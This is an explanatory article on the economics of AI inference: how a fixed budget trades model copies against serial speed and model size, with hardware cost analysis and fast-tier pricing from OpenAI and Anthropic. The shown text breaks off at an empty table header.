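# Allocating inference compute among more AI instances, faster serial speed and larger models

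## What can a fixed inference budget buy?

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers. Loading it onto specialised chips and running it is called inference, and the chips cost money for every hour they run. A company that wants its models to do AI research, writing code and planning experiments much as its human staff do, has to work within an inference budget, which is the money or chip time available per hour for running trained models. This budget doesn't cover training new models or running the experiments.

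A fixed inference budget can pay for hundreds of copies of a small, cheap model, a few dozen copies that run faster at a higher price each, or a larger model that does better work but costs more per word and is often slower. How much research each option produces depends partly on these prices and partly on how research gets done. Another hundred AI researchers may add little if the first hundred already cover the promising ideas, and faster ones may just spend longer waiting for experiments to finish.

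### Tokens, copies and speed

Language models process text as tokens, each roughly a short word or part of a longer one, and write one token at a time. For each new token, the chips combine the latest token and stored results from the earlier text with the model's parameters (numbers set during training) to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

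This is why running a model has a cost per token. Each pass uses electricity and takes up time on chips that someone has bought or rented. The cost of one token is the hourly cost of the chips divided by the number of tokens they produce in that hour. A model with more parameters generally needs more arithmetic and memory for each pass, so its tokens cost more. Generating each piece of text faster also raises the cost per token, because the chips can work on fewer pieces at once.

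A copy is one running instance of a model, working on its own thread of tasks, and N is the number of copies. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, notes that companies commonly train a leading model on tens of thousands of chips, while running an instance of it takes a few dozen. Those chips usually serve many threads at the same time, so a copy, as defined here, does not need chips of its own.

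Serial speed is the number of tokens that one copy generates per second, and s is that speed as a multiple of the standard speed. A company can double its total output by running twice as many copies, but no single chain of reasoning will finish sooner, because each token depends on the tokens before it.

Capability is how well a model does a given task, as distinct from how fast or how often it runs. Companies sell speed separately from capability. Anthropic, for example, offers a fast mode that runs the same Claude model up to 2.5 times faster, with unchanged quality, at a higher price per token.

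### The budget identity

These quantities fit together in one line of arithmetic:

**budget per hour = copies × tokens per hour per copy × cost per token**

The cost of inference is the number of AI instances times the tokens each one processes times the cost per token. Under a fixed budget, raising one of these three numbers means lowering at least one other. The cost per token rises with both the model's capability and the speed at which it runs.

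To separate the two effects, let p be the price of a token from some model at standard speed, and let m, the price multiple, be the price at the faster speed divided by p. If r is the standard speed in tokens per second, one copy writes 3,600 × r × s tokens an hour, and each of them costs m × p. A budget of B dollars an hour then pays for

N = B / (3,600 × r × s × m × p)

copies. Speed appears in the denominator twice. A faster copy gets through more tokens in an hour, and it also pays more for each one, so the number of copies falls by a factor of s × m. The total number of tokens falls only by a factor of m.

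### What $1,000 an hour buys

OpenAI released two models in November 2026 that suit a worked example. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as an efficient one for everyday work. OpenAI charges $40 per million output tokens for Astra and $10 for Sol, and its fast tier doubles the price.

Suppose both models write 50 tokens per second at standard speed. This figure is illustrative but close to the speeds of comparable models. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, measured the earlier GPT-6 Astra at 54 tokens per second, and its *Grok 4.6 vs GPT-5.6 Sol* lists those two models at 59 and 65. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) advertised up to 750 tokens per second, or up to 14 times the standard speed of GPT-5.6 Sol, which implies a standard speed of about 54.

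At 50 tokens per second, a copy writes 180,000 tokens an hour. For Astra that costs $7.20, so $1,000 pays for about 139 copies for an hour. The other rows are calculated the same way.

| Purchase | Price per million output tokens | Tokens per second, per copy | Cost of one copy per hour | Copies | Total tokens per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, standard | $40 | 50 | $7.20 | 139 | 25 million |
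| GPT-6.2 Astra, fast | $80 | 125 | $36.00 | 28 | 12.5 million |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, standard | $10 | 50 | $1.80 | 556 | 100 million |

With the fast tier, s is 2.5 and m is 2, so the company gets a fifth as many copies and half as many tokens. It can also combine the options. Sol on the fast tier costs $20 per million tokens, or $9 an hour per copy, so the budget that buys 139 copies of Astra at ordinary speed would buy about 111 copies of Sol, the weaker model, running 2.5 times as fast. Or the company could split the budget evenly and run 69 copies of Astra alongside 278 of Sol, both at ordinary speed.

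The 2.5 is a maximum, since OpenAI's *Fast mode* lists speeds of "up to" that multiple. Speeds in real traffic can be much lower. *GPT-6 Astra (Fast)*, a page from Vercel, which routes requests to many models, reported a median of 84 tokens per second for the previous Astra's fast tier. If GPT-6.2 Astra ran at 84 tokens per second, the $1,000 would pay for about 41 copies, each running at 1.7 times the standard speed.

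### What the example leaves out

The largest omission is the cost of input. A model doing research reads far more than it writes, because each time it runs a program or opens a file, it has to read everything so far before it can continue. For example, a copy of Astra might have 100,000 tokens of code and notes in its context and write 500 tokens between one such step and the next (both numbers are made up). The 500 output tokens would cost 2 cents, while reading the 100,000 tokens at the full input price of $8 per million would cost 80 cents. The budget would then pay for three or four copies instead of 139.

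With caching, the provider keeps the results of processing the earlier text and charges much less to reuse them. Astra's cached price is $0.40 per million tokens, so rereading costs 4 cents a step, the whole step costs 6 cents, and the budget pays for about 46 copies. The real bill would be slightly higher, since OpenAI also charges for adding new text to the cache. The cached price was $1 per million for the earlier GPT-6 Astra. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, called the cut "great news for longer running agentic sessions", and it saves 6 cents a step in this example.

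Including the cost of input lowers the absolute numbers a great deal but barely changes the comparison. OpenAI's prices for Sol are a quarter of Astra's for input, cached input and output, and the fast tier doubles all three prices. As long as the copies read and write in the same proportions, the figures of 139, 28 and 556 all shrink by the same factor.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page prices the model by the number of tokens used, so a copy adds nothing to the token bill while it waits for an experiment. If standard copies of Astra spent half their time waiting, $1,000 an hour would cover about 278 of them. Fast copies finish thinking sooner and so spend a larger share of the day waiting, which would more than double the number of them that the budget covers. A company that runs models on its own chips gets this saving only if it can use the chips for other work during the waits.

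Such a company does not pay list prices either. Running Astra costs OpenAI some undisclosed fraction of $40 per million tokens. Outsiders cannot easily work out that cost from the hardware, because OpenAI has not published the size of its recent flagships. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max)* notes this about the previous one. The list price stands in for cost here, which is fair for comparing Astra with Sol only if OpenAI takes a similar margin on both.

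### Three kinds of superintelligence

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described three forms that a mind far beyond the human level could take: speed, collective and quality superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, and it improves when someone adds more of them or organises them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all, though it need not be faster at other work. Bostrom thought that the forms suit different tasks but that each could eventually produce the others. According to *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's guide to Bostrom's chapter on these forms, someone thinking ten times faster would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching in parallel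 would find it only a bit sooner. The guide infers that a fast mind can do anything a comparable group can, at least as well. Groups may have an advantage because they bring varied knowledge and approaches, but the guide replies that a single fast mind could vary its approach over time.

That argument compares ten times the speed with ten times the people, but a buyer with a fixed budget can never choose between equal multiples. In the example, the same budget buys either 2.5 times the speed or five times as many copies, so even someone who fully accepts the guide's reasoning must still decide whether the extra speed is worth more than the extra copies.

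### Effective research labor

A common unit makes it easier to compare 139 copies of Astra with 28 faster ones or 556 copies of Sol. Effective research labor measures a set of AI copies by the number of standard researchers who would make the same progress. If the 139 copies move a project forward as far in a month as 60 standard researchers would, their effective research labor is 60, however many tokens they used.

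Token counts are a poor measure of what a budget buys, because models need different numbers of tokens to get the same result. They would be a far more convenient unit, since every bill states them exactly, and they would put Sol well ahead, with 100 million an hour to Astra's 25 million. But when GPT-6 Astra came out in September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it tied Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on an index of coding tasks at about 60% of the cost per task. The saving came mainly from using fewer tokens than any other agent in the index, so a ranking by tokens used would have put Astra last.

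Even a single model can use very different amounts of compute on the same task. OpenAI lets users set how much effort a model puts into reasoning, and Willison tests new models by asking for a drawing of a pelican riding a bicycle. GPT-6.2 Astra's drawing cost 11.55 cents at the "high" setting and 88.71 cents at "max", which at a fixed price per token means nearly eight times as many tokens. The extra tokens produced a better picture, with layered feathers, a red scarf and a wing on the handlebars, but hardly one eight times as good.

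Cost per finished task is a better guide than tokens, and it can differ greatly from what token prices suggest. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol scores 57 on the firm's general capability index, the same as the two-month-old GPT-6 Astra. Sol costs about 15% as much per task, although its output tokens cost 20% as much. GPT-6.2 Astra scores five points higher than either. The gap between the two GPT-6.2 models depends on the task, and on a trial robotics benchmark they scored 79 and 78.

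These scores don't show how many copies of Sol could replace one copy of Astra on a research project. Benchmark tasks are separate jobs, each with its own score. On a research project, 556 copies of Sol may all have the same first idea and run the same test, and if Sol cannot do one of the steps, adding copies may not get the project past it.

Epoch AI's simple formula for output shows that a measure of labor has to capture both the computing power spent on training a model, T, and the computing power spent on running it, I. Epoch assumes that doubling I doubles the output, because twice as many copies do twice the work. It also assumes that a developer can cut T by a factor of x and restore the output by multiplying I by x^c. Together these assumptions imply that output is proportional to I × T^c. Epoch's earlier work suggests that c is around 1, with substantial uncertainty. If c is exactly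 1, doubling the training compute doubles what a fixed inference budget can produce, which is the same gain as doubling the inference budget.

The formula overstates how much extra copies add to research. Epoch itself lists the assumption that output scales linearly with the number of AI workers among its model's unrealistic features. It also expects the tradeoff between training and inference to hold over only a few orders of magnitude. The formula omits serial speed, so a developer who took it literally would never pay for a fast tier, where the same money buys half as many tokens from the same model.

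One fast copy of Astra costs as much as five standard copies of Astra, or twenty of Sol. If every additional copy contributed as much as the one before, a fast copy would have to do the work of five standard copies to justify its price. That seems unlikely, since it writes only 2.5 times as many tokens as one standard copy. The fast tier starts to make sense when the extra standard copies would add little, or when the project is waiting on a line of reasoning that only one copy at a time can pursue.

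## Why does faster generation cost more per token?

Some of the premium on OpenAI's fast tier may be profit margin, but some must come from the higher cost of generating each token. The same chips can serve hundreds of requests slowly or a handful quickly, and they produce far fewer tokens in total when they serve a handful.

### What the chips do for each token

Most AI chips keep a model's parameters, or weights, in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor. To generate one token, the processor reads the weights from this memory and uses each one in a multiplication and an addition. A model has dozens of layers, which run one after another. If the model is too large for one chip, several chips each hold part of every layer, and they must combine their partial results a few times per layer before they can continue.

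Epoch AI's *Inference economics of language models* divides the time to generate a token into arithmetic, reading from memory, sending data between chips, and fixed delays, which an operation incurs however little data it handles. On a server with eight of NVIDIA's 2022 H100 chips, one method of combining the chips' results takes 30 microseconds even for a single byte. In an 80-layer model that combined results this way four times per layer, these delays alone would take almost 10 milliseconds per token, limiting the model to about 100 tokens per second.

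Chips handle input much more efficiently than output. They can process all the tokens of a prompt together, so one read of the weights serves thousands of tokens, but they generate output tokens one at a time. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) argues that memory and the delays between chips limit text generation far more than arithmetic does. Between 2012 and 2022, the speed of 64-bit arithmetic on NVIDIA's chips rose 80-fold, while memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip reads its memory) rose only 17-fold.

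### Why large batches are cheap

A chip that has read a weight can use it for many requests before moving on to the next one. The batch size, b, is the number of requests that the chips process together in one pass through the model. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, starts from a model that fits on one chip and handles short texts:

time per token = max(qP / M, 2Pb / A)

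P is the number of parameters, q is the number of bytes per parameter, M is the memory bandwidth, and A is the number of arithmetic operations per second. The formula takes the larger of the two times because the chip can read and calculate at the same time. Each pass generates one token per request, so the chip time per token is the expression divided by b.

For example, an H100 reads 3.3 trillion bytes a second and can do about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If it runs a model with 8 billion parameters at two bytes each, reading the weights takes 4.8 milliseconds, and the arithmetic for one request takes 16 microseconds. The arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. A second request adds another 16 microseconds of arithmetic and no reading, so both requests run at the original speed for half the cost each. This continues until arithmetic takes as long as reading,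 at the critical batch size:

b* = qA / 2M

The critical batch size for the H100 is about 303 requests. If the chip rents for $2 an hour, a million tokens cost $2.69 at a batch size of 1 and just under one cent at 303. Beyond that point, each request gets slower and the cost per token stops falling. The formula doesn't depend on model size, so a bigger model has the same critical batch size on the same chip.

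In this simplest case, batches smaller than b* aren't any faster, so a provider with enough customers should always fill the batch up to b*. Speed and cost don't conflict until texts get longer or the model needs several chips.

Longer texts add time to each token because the chips have to reread the stored results from all the earlier text, called the KV cache. Requests can share these results only if their texts begin the same way. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) analyzes Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, running on a GB200 NVL72, a rack that links 72 of NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips. At full bandwidth, reading the weights takes 0.87 milliseconds per token, and each request with 8,000 tokens of input adds about half a microsecond for its own cache. Going from 100 simultaneous requests to 870 makes each token take about 40% longer, but the rack produces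 six times as many tokens. At around 870 requests, arithmetic becomes the limit and the gains in total output stop. With 25,000 tokens of input per request, those gains stop at 130 requests.

In *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference*, Pope, Douglas and colleagues at Google (2022) measured the conflict between speed and cost on PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, running on 64 of the company's own chips. Generating 64 tokens for each request took 6.0 seconds in a batch of 512 requests and 1.82 seconds in a batch of 64. The smaller batch was 3.3 times as fast but used 2.4 times as much chip time per token. Part of the speedup came from storing the weights in 8 bits instead of 16. Batches smaller than 64 were hardly any faster, so a provider had no reason to use them.

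### How many chips make a model fastest?

A provider can also speed up a model by splitting its weights among more chips. If K chips share the weights, each one reads and multiplies only 1/K of them. But the chips then have to combine their partial results in an operation called an all-reduce, which takes longer as K grows.

In Erdil's toy model, each all-reduce takes 2h(√K − 1), where h is the time a message takes to travel between neighbouring chips, about one microsecond. The square root appears because it is best to split a large matrix into a grid, so that only about √K of the K chips take part in each all-reduce. The factor of 2 appears because data must travel round those chips twice, once to sum the results and once to distribute them. A standard model needs four all-reduces per layer.

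Let D be 4 × h × the number of layers, and let R be qP/M, the time one chip would need to read all the weights. The critical batch size is still the best choice for any number of chips, since it makes the arithmetic take exactly as long as the reading. The time per token is then

time per token = 2D(√K − 1) + R/K

With more chips the reading time falls and the communication time rises. Setting the derivative with respect to K to zero gives D/√K = R/K², and therefore

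K* = (R/D)^(2/3)

minimum time per token = 3 × D^(2/3) × R^(1/3) − 2D

One example is Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers. On H100s with 16-bit weights, R is 42.4 milliseconds and D is 0.32. The last column below shows the chip time per token divided by the minimum the arithmetic alone would need.

| Chips | Communication (ms) | Reading weights (ms) | Tokens per second | Cost relative to arithmetic minimum |
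|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 10.61 | 89 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 1.17 | 5.30 | 154 | 1.2 |
| 16 | 1.92 | 2.65 | 219 | 1.7 |
| 26 | 2.62 | 1.63 | 235 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 5.76 | 0.42 | 162 | 14.6 |

On this hardware, the model runs fastest on 26 chips. On 100 chips it is slower, because the chips spend nearly all their time passing results to each other. Going from 16 chips to 26 makes the model only 7% faster but raises the cost per token by half.

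Even at top speed, each token costs only about three times the arithmetic minimum. The formula shows that at the best number of chips, communication takes two thirds of the time and reading takes one third (ignoring the small 2D term), so the chips do useful work, on full batches, for about a third of the time. The exact cost multiple is 2.6 for Llama 3 70B, and it gets closer to three for larger models.

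### Why the real frontier is steeper

The speed-cost frontier is the lowest cost per token achievable at each serial speed, for a given model and hardware. Erdil calls the factor of three unrealistic because real frontiers cover a much wider range of costs. He attributes the narrow range to the toy model's assumption that the links between chips can carry any amount of data at once.

In reality, an all-reduce carries data for every request in the batch, so larger batches take longer to send. In Erdil's example, a batch of 100 requests per chip, for a model whose layers are 10,000 numbers wide, adds 16 microseconds to each all-reduce. An 80-layer model needs 320 all-reduces per token, so this adds 5 milliseconds per token, more than the total time per token at the toy model's best setting. A provider can avoid most of this delay by shrinking the batch well below b*, but then fewer requests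 share each read of the weights, so each token costs more.

Limited network bandwidth therefore makes it expensive to approach the maximum speed, but the fixed delays are what set that maximum. Epoch AI, citing the researcher Jacob Steinhardt, notes that without these delays a provider could keep quadrupling the speed for each doubling of the cost per token just by adding chips.

Fixed delays also matter inside a single chip. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, ran models with 7 to 8 billion parameters for one request at a time on four kinds of NVIDIA chip. The H100 has eleven times the memory bandwidth of the L4, a cheap chip, but was only about four times as fast. The L4 used 81% of its bandwidth and the H100 only 27%. Chen attributes this to the time the host computer takes to launch each of the many small programs that make up a layer, and tested the explanation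 by recording the whole sequence once and replaying it. Replaying made the H100 26% faster and the L4 just 3% faster, so launch delays slow the fast chip more. They don't explain the whole gap, because the H100 still took 11.8 milliseconds per token, down from 14.8, and reading the weights should take less than 5.

Larger systems show similar losses. Epoch AI fitted its formulas to 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, which has the same basic design as K2.6, and found that the chips achieved about 30% of their stated memory bandwidth. The fit also included a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds for each pass through the model, nearly six times the ideal time for reading the weights. That delay alone would limit a request to 200 passes per second. The bandwidth and delay estimates are rough because they include the effects of everything the formulas leave out, including most of the communication between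 chips.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, publishes measured frontiers for current hardware. The table combines figures from its *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* and *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar*, on two open models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The costs are what a very large cloud company would pay to own and run the chips, per million input and output tokens combined. The B300 and GB300 are both from NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, and the GB300 NVL72 links 72 such chips in a rack.

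| Model | Tokens per second, per request | Cost on GB300 NVL72 | Cost on B300 | Simultaneous requests, GB300 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 95 | $0.052 | $0.080 | 690 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 167 | $0.135 | $0.366 | 181 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 240 | $0.667 | $0.651 | 23 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70 | $0.009 | $0.037 | 530 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 111 | $0.028 | $0.073 | 172 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 151 | $0.179 | $0.121 | 1 |

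The V4 Pro costs are so low because that test replays coding-agent sessions, in which most of the input comes from a cache. Even if a provider picks the cheaper hardware at each speed, the cost per token rises about 13-fold when R1 goes from 95 to 240 tokens per second or V4 Pro goes from 70 to 151. Those are speedups of 2.2 to 2.5 times. Most of the cost increase comes in the last step. Going from 95 to 167 tokens per second multiplies R1's cost by only 2.6. How much more a fast mode costs therefore depends heavily on where the standard speed lies on the curve.

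Batch sizes fall as the cost per token rises. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar* shows the same pattern on the older GB200 rack, where the cost per million tokens rises from $0.058 to $0.705 as the number of simultaneous requests drops from about 1,200 to 27.

Measurements also show this ceiling. According to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens*, neither the B300 nor the GB300 NVL72 could run V4 Pro at 200 tokens per second per request in the coding-agent test. Both reached that speed in a simpler test with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, at $1.41 and $2.10 per million tokens respectively.

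H100 figures are now mainly of historical interest. *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026) reports that a GB300 NVL72 has 20 times the throughput of H100s at 40 tokens per second per user and 100 times at 120. The gap probably widens because 120 tokens per second is near the maximum speed of H100s with a large model. In Erdil's more detailed model, which includes network bandwidth, H100s reach at most 122 tokens per second for Llama 3.1 405B and 215 for DeepSeek-V3, even with 8-bit weights and a smaller model to speed up generation (explained below).

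### Larger dense models are slower

Erdil's formula also shows how top speed depends on size for a dense model, which uses every parameter for every token. The minimum time per token is roughly proportional to D^(2/3) × R^(1/3), where D grows with the number of layers and R with the number of parameters. In one well-known family of dense models, the number of layers rose roughly with the fourth root of the parameter count. With that scaling, the minimum time per token grows with the square root of the parameter count (2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 = 1/2), so a dense model with four times the parameters has half the top speed.

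The PaLM models fit the square-root rule well. Erdil takes best times of 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token from Pope and colleagues, for versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. Starting from 4 milliseconds, the rule predicts 11 and 33 for the two larger models. The largest matches almost exactly, and the middle one is somewhat slower than predicted. Pope and colleagues had already estimated a square-root relationship from the same data, and Erdil adds a reason for it.

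Newer models provide a separate check on the rule. If an 8-billion-parameter Llama runs at 400 tokens per second, the rule predicts 135 for the 70-billion version and 56 for the 405-billion version. Erdil found both predictions consistent with the speeds that leading providers achieved on NVIDIA hardware in 2024.

He also warns against reading too much into the agreement, since the toy model omits several things that should slow large models further. The square-root rule can also be inaccurate when the number of layers doesn't follow the fourth-root pattern. The toy model's maximum speeds on H100s are 966 tokens per second for Llama 3 8B and 234 for Llama 3 70B, a fourfold drop where the square-root rule predicts a threefold one. The 70B model has 2.5 times as many layers as the 8B model, while the fourth-root pattern would give it only 1.7 times as many. Adding layers slows a model more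 than making each layer wider, because every layer adds its own delays.

### Guessing ahead with a small model

Speculative decoding partly avoids this problem by producing several tokens in one pass of the large model. A small, fast model first guesses the next few tokens. The large model then processes all the guesses together, as it would a prompt, and computes its own probability for each. The software accepts a guess with probability min(1, p/q), where p and q are the large and small models' probabilities for that token. At the first rejection, it discards the remaining guesses and draws a replacement for the rejected one from a corrected distribution. The resulting text follows the same probabilities as if the large model had generated it alone.

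If each guess has the same chance α of being accepted, a round produces (1 − α^γ)/(1 − α) tokens on average, and

time per token = (1 − α)(t_large + γ × t_small) / (1 − α^γ)

where t_large and t_small are the times for one pass of each model. Erdil measured acceptance rates of 0.7 to 0.9 for pairs of Llama models. At 0.8, with a small model that takes a tenth as long per pass, four guesses produce 2.95 tokens per round and make generation 2.1 times as fast. Seven guesses are best, at 2.3 times. With more, the small model spends too long on guesses that the large one never gets to use.

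The gain depends on how much faster the small model is, and the square-root rule implies that it has to be very much smaller. An 8-billion-parameter model should take about a third as long per pass as one with 70 billion, which limits the speedup to about 1.25 times at the same acceptance rate. Against a 405-billion model it should take a seventh as long, and the speedup reaches 2. Erdil's detailed model gives similar results for H100s. Speculative decoding raises Llama 3 70B from 69 to 95 tokens per second at almost the same cost, and Llama 3.1 405B from 35 to 71 for 12% more per token. (His text claims a larger gain for the 70B model, 66% at a fixed cost.)

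Methods have improved since then, and Epoch AI reports that the best now triple the rate at which a system writes output for a given batch size. Many models now have extra components that make the guesses, so they don't need a separate small model. Across a whole request the gain is closer to 1.6 to 2 times, because guessing doesn't speed up input processing. Guessing also stops helping once the batch is so large that arithmetic limits speed, since checking several guesses takes more arithmetic. So it is most useful to a provider that wants speed and already runs small batches. Most large providers probably use it, in which case the published speeds of their models already include the gain.

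### Chips that keep the weights on the processor

Faster memory raises a model's top speed only modestly. In the toy model, top speed rises with the cube root of memory bandwidth, so doubling the bandwidth makes a model 26% faster. Erdil estimates that Llama 3 70B can generate at most 105, 132 and 152 tokens per second on three generations of NVIDIA's data-centre chips, a total gain of about 45%.

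Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), who work at NVIDIA, are more optimistic about memory in *Efficient LLM Inference*. Their formula, like Erdil's, adds communication time to the larger of reading time and arithmetic time, but they assume that 128 chips can synchronise in 1.5 microseconds. Llama 3.1 405B then reaches 776 tokens per second on chips with ordinary HBM, six times Erdil's ceiling for H100s. They find that doubling or quadrupling memory bandwidth gives very large gains, but beyond that, communication delays again limit speed. Whether better memory is worth buying therefore depends on how quickly the chips can exchange results. Their speeds are upper limits because they assume near-perfect software.

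Chips generate far fewer tokens in total when they serve each user at close to the top speed. The same 128 chips that generate 776 tokens per second for one user could generate 337,000 per second in total for users who each get 28. For Llama 3 70B with short texts, running 10% below the top speed multiplies the output per watt by nearly 30.

Some companies now store weights mainly in SRAM, memory built into the processor itself, instead of HBM. SRAM is much faster than HBM, but it takes up a lot of chip space and costs far more per byte. Cerebras goes furthest by making a single chip out of a whole silicon wafer. According to Xie and colleagues, its WSE-3 holds 44 gigabytes of SRAM and reads it at 21 petabytes per second, so it could read its entire memory in about two microseconds. A GB300 NVL72 would need 36 milliseconds to read its own. Most communication also stays on the wafer, which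 avoids slow transfers between chips.

The drawback is that a wafer has little memory. A single current GPU package has 288 gigabytes of HBM, 6.5 times the memory of an entire wafer. Kimi K2.6 takes up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, so it would need 12 wafers for its weights, without counting users' KV caches. Xie and colleagues estimate that the parts for one Cerebras system cost $450,000, so the parts for 12 would cost $5.4 million. One GB300 NVL72 rack has room for about 40 copies of the same weights, and can use that space to serve many users at once. Linking wafers is also awkward because each one can exchange only 150 gigabytes per second with outside hardware.

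Chips that rely on SRAM can generate tokens quickly. OpenAI's Ultrafast mode, advertised at up to 750 tokens per second, runs on hardware from Cerebras, which makes such chips. But Ma and Patterson regard relying on SRAM alone as a failed idea. Cerebras and Groq, another maker of these chips, both had to add external memory once language models outgrew what fits on a chip.

Groq's chips are much smaller, with about half a gigabyte of SRAM each. NVIDIA licensed the technology in December 2025 and now sells it as the NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX, a rack of 256 chips with 128 gigabytes of SRAM and 12 terabytes of slower memory. The racks share the computation of every layer with ordinary GPUs. In August 2026 NVIDIA announced that the system had generated 3,400 tokens per second in a test by Artificial Analysis with 100,000-token texts, four times as fast as the nearest alternative. The test used Gemma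 4 31B, which has only 31 billion parameters, so a frontier model would be slower.

These chips make higher speeds possible, but they don't make slow generation cheaper. Davies and colleagues estimate that SRAM-based designs are nearly ten times less cost-effective than HBM at low speeds, and at least ten times more cost-effective at the highest speeds when running a small model on short texts. According to ServeTheHome, NVIDIA sells its LPX racks as an optional addition for customers who value quick responses. A lab that wants as many copies of a model as possible is better off with HBM, but SRAM may be cheaper for a lab that needs a few very fast copies.

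The cost of high speed can also fall quickly while the price of ordinary tokens stays the same. Cerebras' latest system, the CS-4, uses the same wafer design as its predecessor, with more power and a higher clock speed. Xie, Shan and Chu (2026) report in *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* that it doubles the speed each user gets from a wafer, at around the same cost as the previous generation.

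## What do buyers pay for speed, and what does that reveal?

Hardware determines the cost of generating a fast token, but providers set its price. OpenAI and Anthropic each sell individual models at more than one speed, so their price lists are some evidence of how much customers value speed.

### One model at seven prices

OpenAI charges between $20 and $240 for a million output tokens from GPT-6.2 Astra, depending on how soon the customer wants them. Input prices change by the same multiples.

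| How the customer buys | Price per million output tokens | Multiple of standard price | Output tokens for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | $20 | 0.5 | 50 million |
| Background, within 8 hours | $24 | 0.6 | 42 million |
| Background, within 2 hours | $28 | 0.7 | 36 million |
| Standard | $40 | 1 | 25 million |
| Fast | $80 | 2 | 12.5 million |
| Ultrafast, until 28 February 2027 | $120 | 3 | 8.3 million |
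| Ultrafast, from 1 March 2027 | $240 | 6 | 4.2 million |

Customers get the discounts for accepting a delay, not slower text generation. With batch processing, a customer submits many requests together and collects the results later, so OpenAI can run them when it has spare chips. OpenAI also sells some models at half price through its Flex scheme, which it is winding down. According to OpenAI's *Flex processing*, the company may reject a Flex request when it is short of capacity, without charging the customer.

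A two-hour delay matters little for one task, but it adds up when each task has to wait for the one before it. If a copy has to take 100 steps in order, and each step is a separate request that uses the full two hours, the work takes more than eight days. A hundred independent tests can all wait at once and finish within two hours. The discounts therefore make it even cheaper to run many copies on separate tasks, but are little use for a single line of reasoning.

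Sail Research, which runs models such as GLM-5.3 for customers, divides its service similarly. It discounts requests with a wider scheduling window by about 45–65% and work with no deadline by about 60–80%. It recommends the wider window for background agents and parallel work, and the full-price option when a person is waiting or "when one agent turn blocks the next".

Choosing Ultrafast greatly reduces the number of copies a buyer can run on the same budget. At standard speed, $1,000 an hour pays for 139 copies of GPT-6.2 Astra. If Ultrafast makes the model six times as fast, the same amount would pay for about 8 Ultrafast copies at the promotional price and 4 from March.

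### The premium has fallen

Anthropic started selling a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 on 7 February 2026. Willison (2026), in *Claude*, reported that it cost $150 per million output tokens instead of the usual $25, six times the price for 2.5 times the speed. Anthropic halved the fast price until 16 February. By June, it was charging $50 for fast output from the newer Opus 4.8, a third of the fast price for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and advertising the same speedup.

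Anthropic's latest flagship, Claude Fable 5.2, costs $40 per million output tokens at standard speed and $80 in fast mode, according to *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026). Anthropic says that the 5.2 models generate tokens up to 30% faster than their predecessors at standard speed, so 2.5 times the standard speed can mean a higher absolute speed than it did for the earlier models.

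OpenAI's customers also get more speed for a smaller premium than they used to. Brave New Coin's *OpenAI Ships GPT-5.5 as Agentic AI Race Turns Into a Weekly Sprint* reported that when GPT-5.5 launched, the fast mode in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, was 1.5 times as fast for 2.5 times the cost. In July 2026 OpenAI raised the fast speed of GPT-5.6 Sol to as much as 2.5 times standard, for which it charges twice the standard rate. The premium in the API, which customers' own programs use, has varied by model. OpenAI's *Pricing* lists fast prices of 1.75 times standard for GPT-4.1, 2 times for GPT-5.4 and 2.5 times for GPT-5.5.

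Ultrafast costs six times the standard price for GPT-6 Astra. The quoted speedups are up to 8 times in Codex and up to 6 times in the API. The speedup in Codex may be larger partly because Codex is slower at standard speed. WorkOS, a software company, timed runs in both at standard speed, and the Codex runs took 1.44 times as long (2,230 seconds against 1,544, with four runs per setup). If that difference also holds for Astra, the same top speed would look like a bigger improvement in Codex. WorkOS concluded that customers who bought the older Codex fast mode were largely paying for speed that the API already offered at the standard price.

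### How to read a premium

We can use a simple formula to infer from each price how much the buyer values speed. Suppose a token's value to the buyer is proportional to speed raised to the power α. If α is 0, the buyer doesn't care about speed. If α is 1, doubling the speed doubles the token's value, and if α is 2, it quadruples the value.

A fixed budget buys 1/m as many tokens at the fast speed, and each is worth s^α times as much as a standard token. The fast tier is the better purchase when s^α is greater than m, which means

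α > ln m / ln s

For Opus 4.6 the threshold is ln 6 / ln 2.5 = 1.96. A buyer gets more value from fast tokens than from standard ones only if their α is above it. The table uses the maximum advertised speeds. It assumes that Ultrafast also costs six times as much in Codex, and that GPT-6.2 Astra gets the same sixfold speedup in the API as GPT-6 Astra.

| Model and tier | Price multiple (m) | Speed multiple (s) | α needed to prefer it to standard |
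|---|---|---|---|
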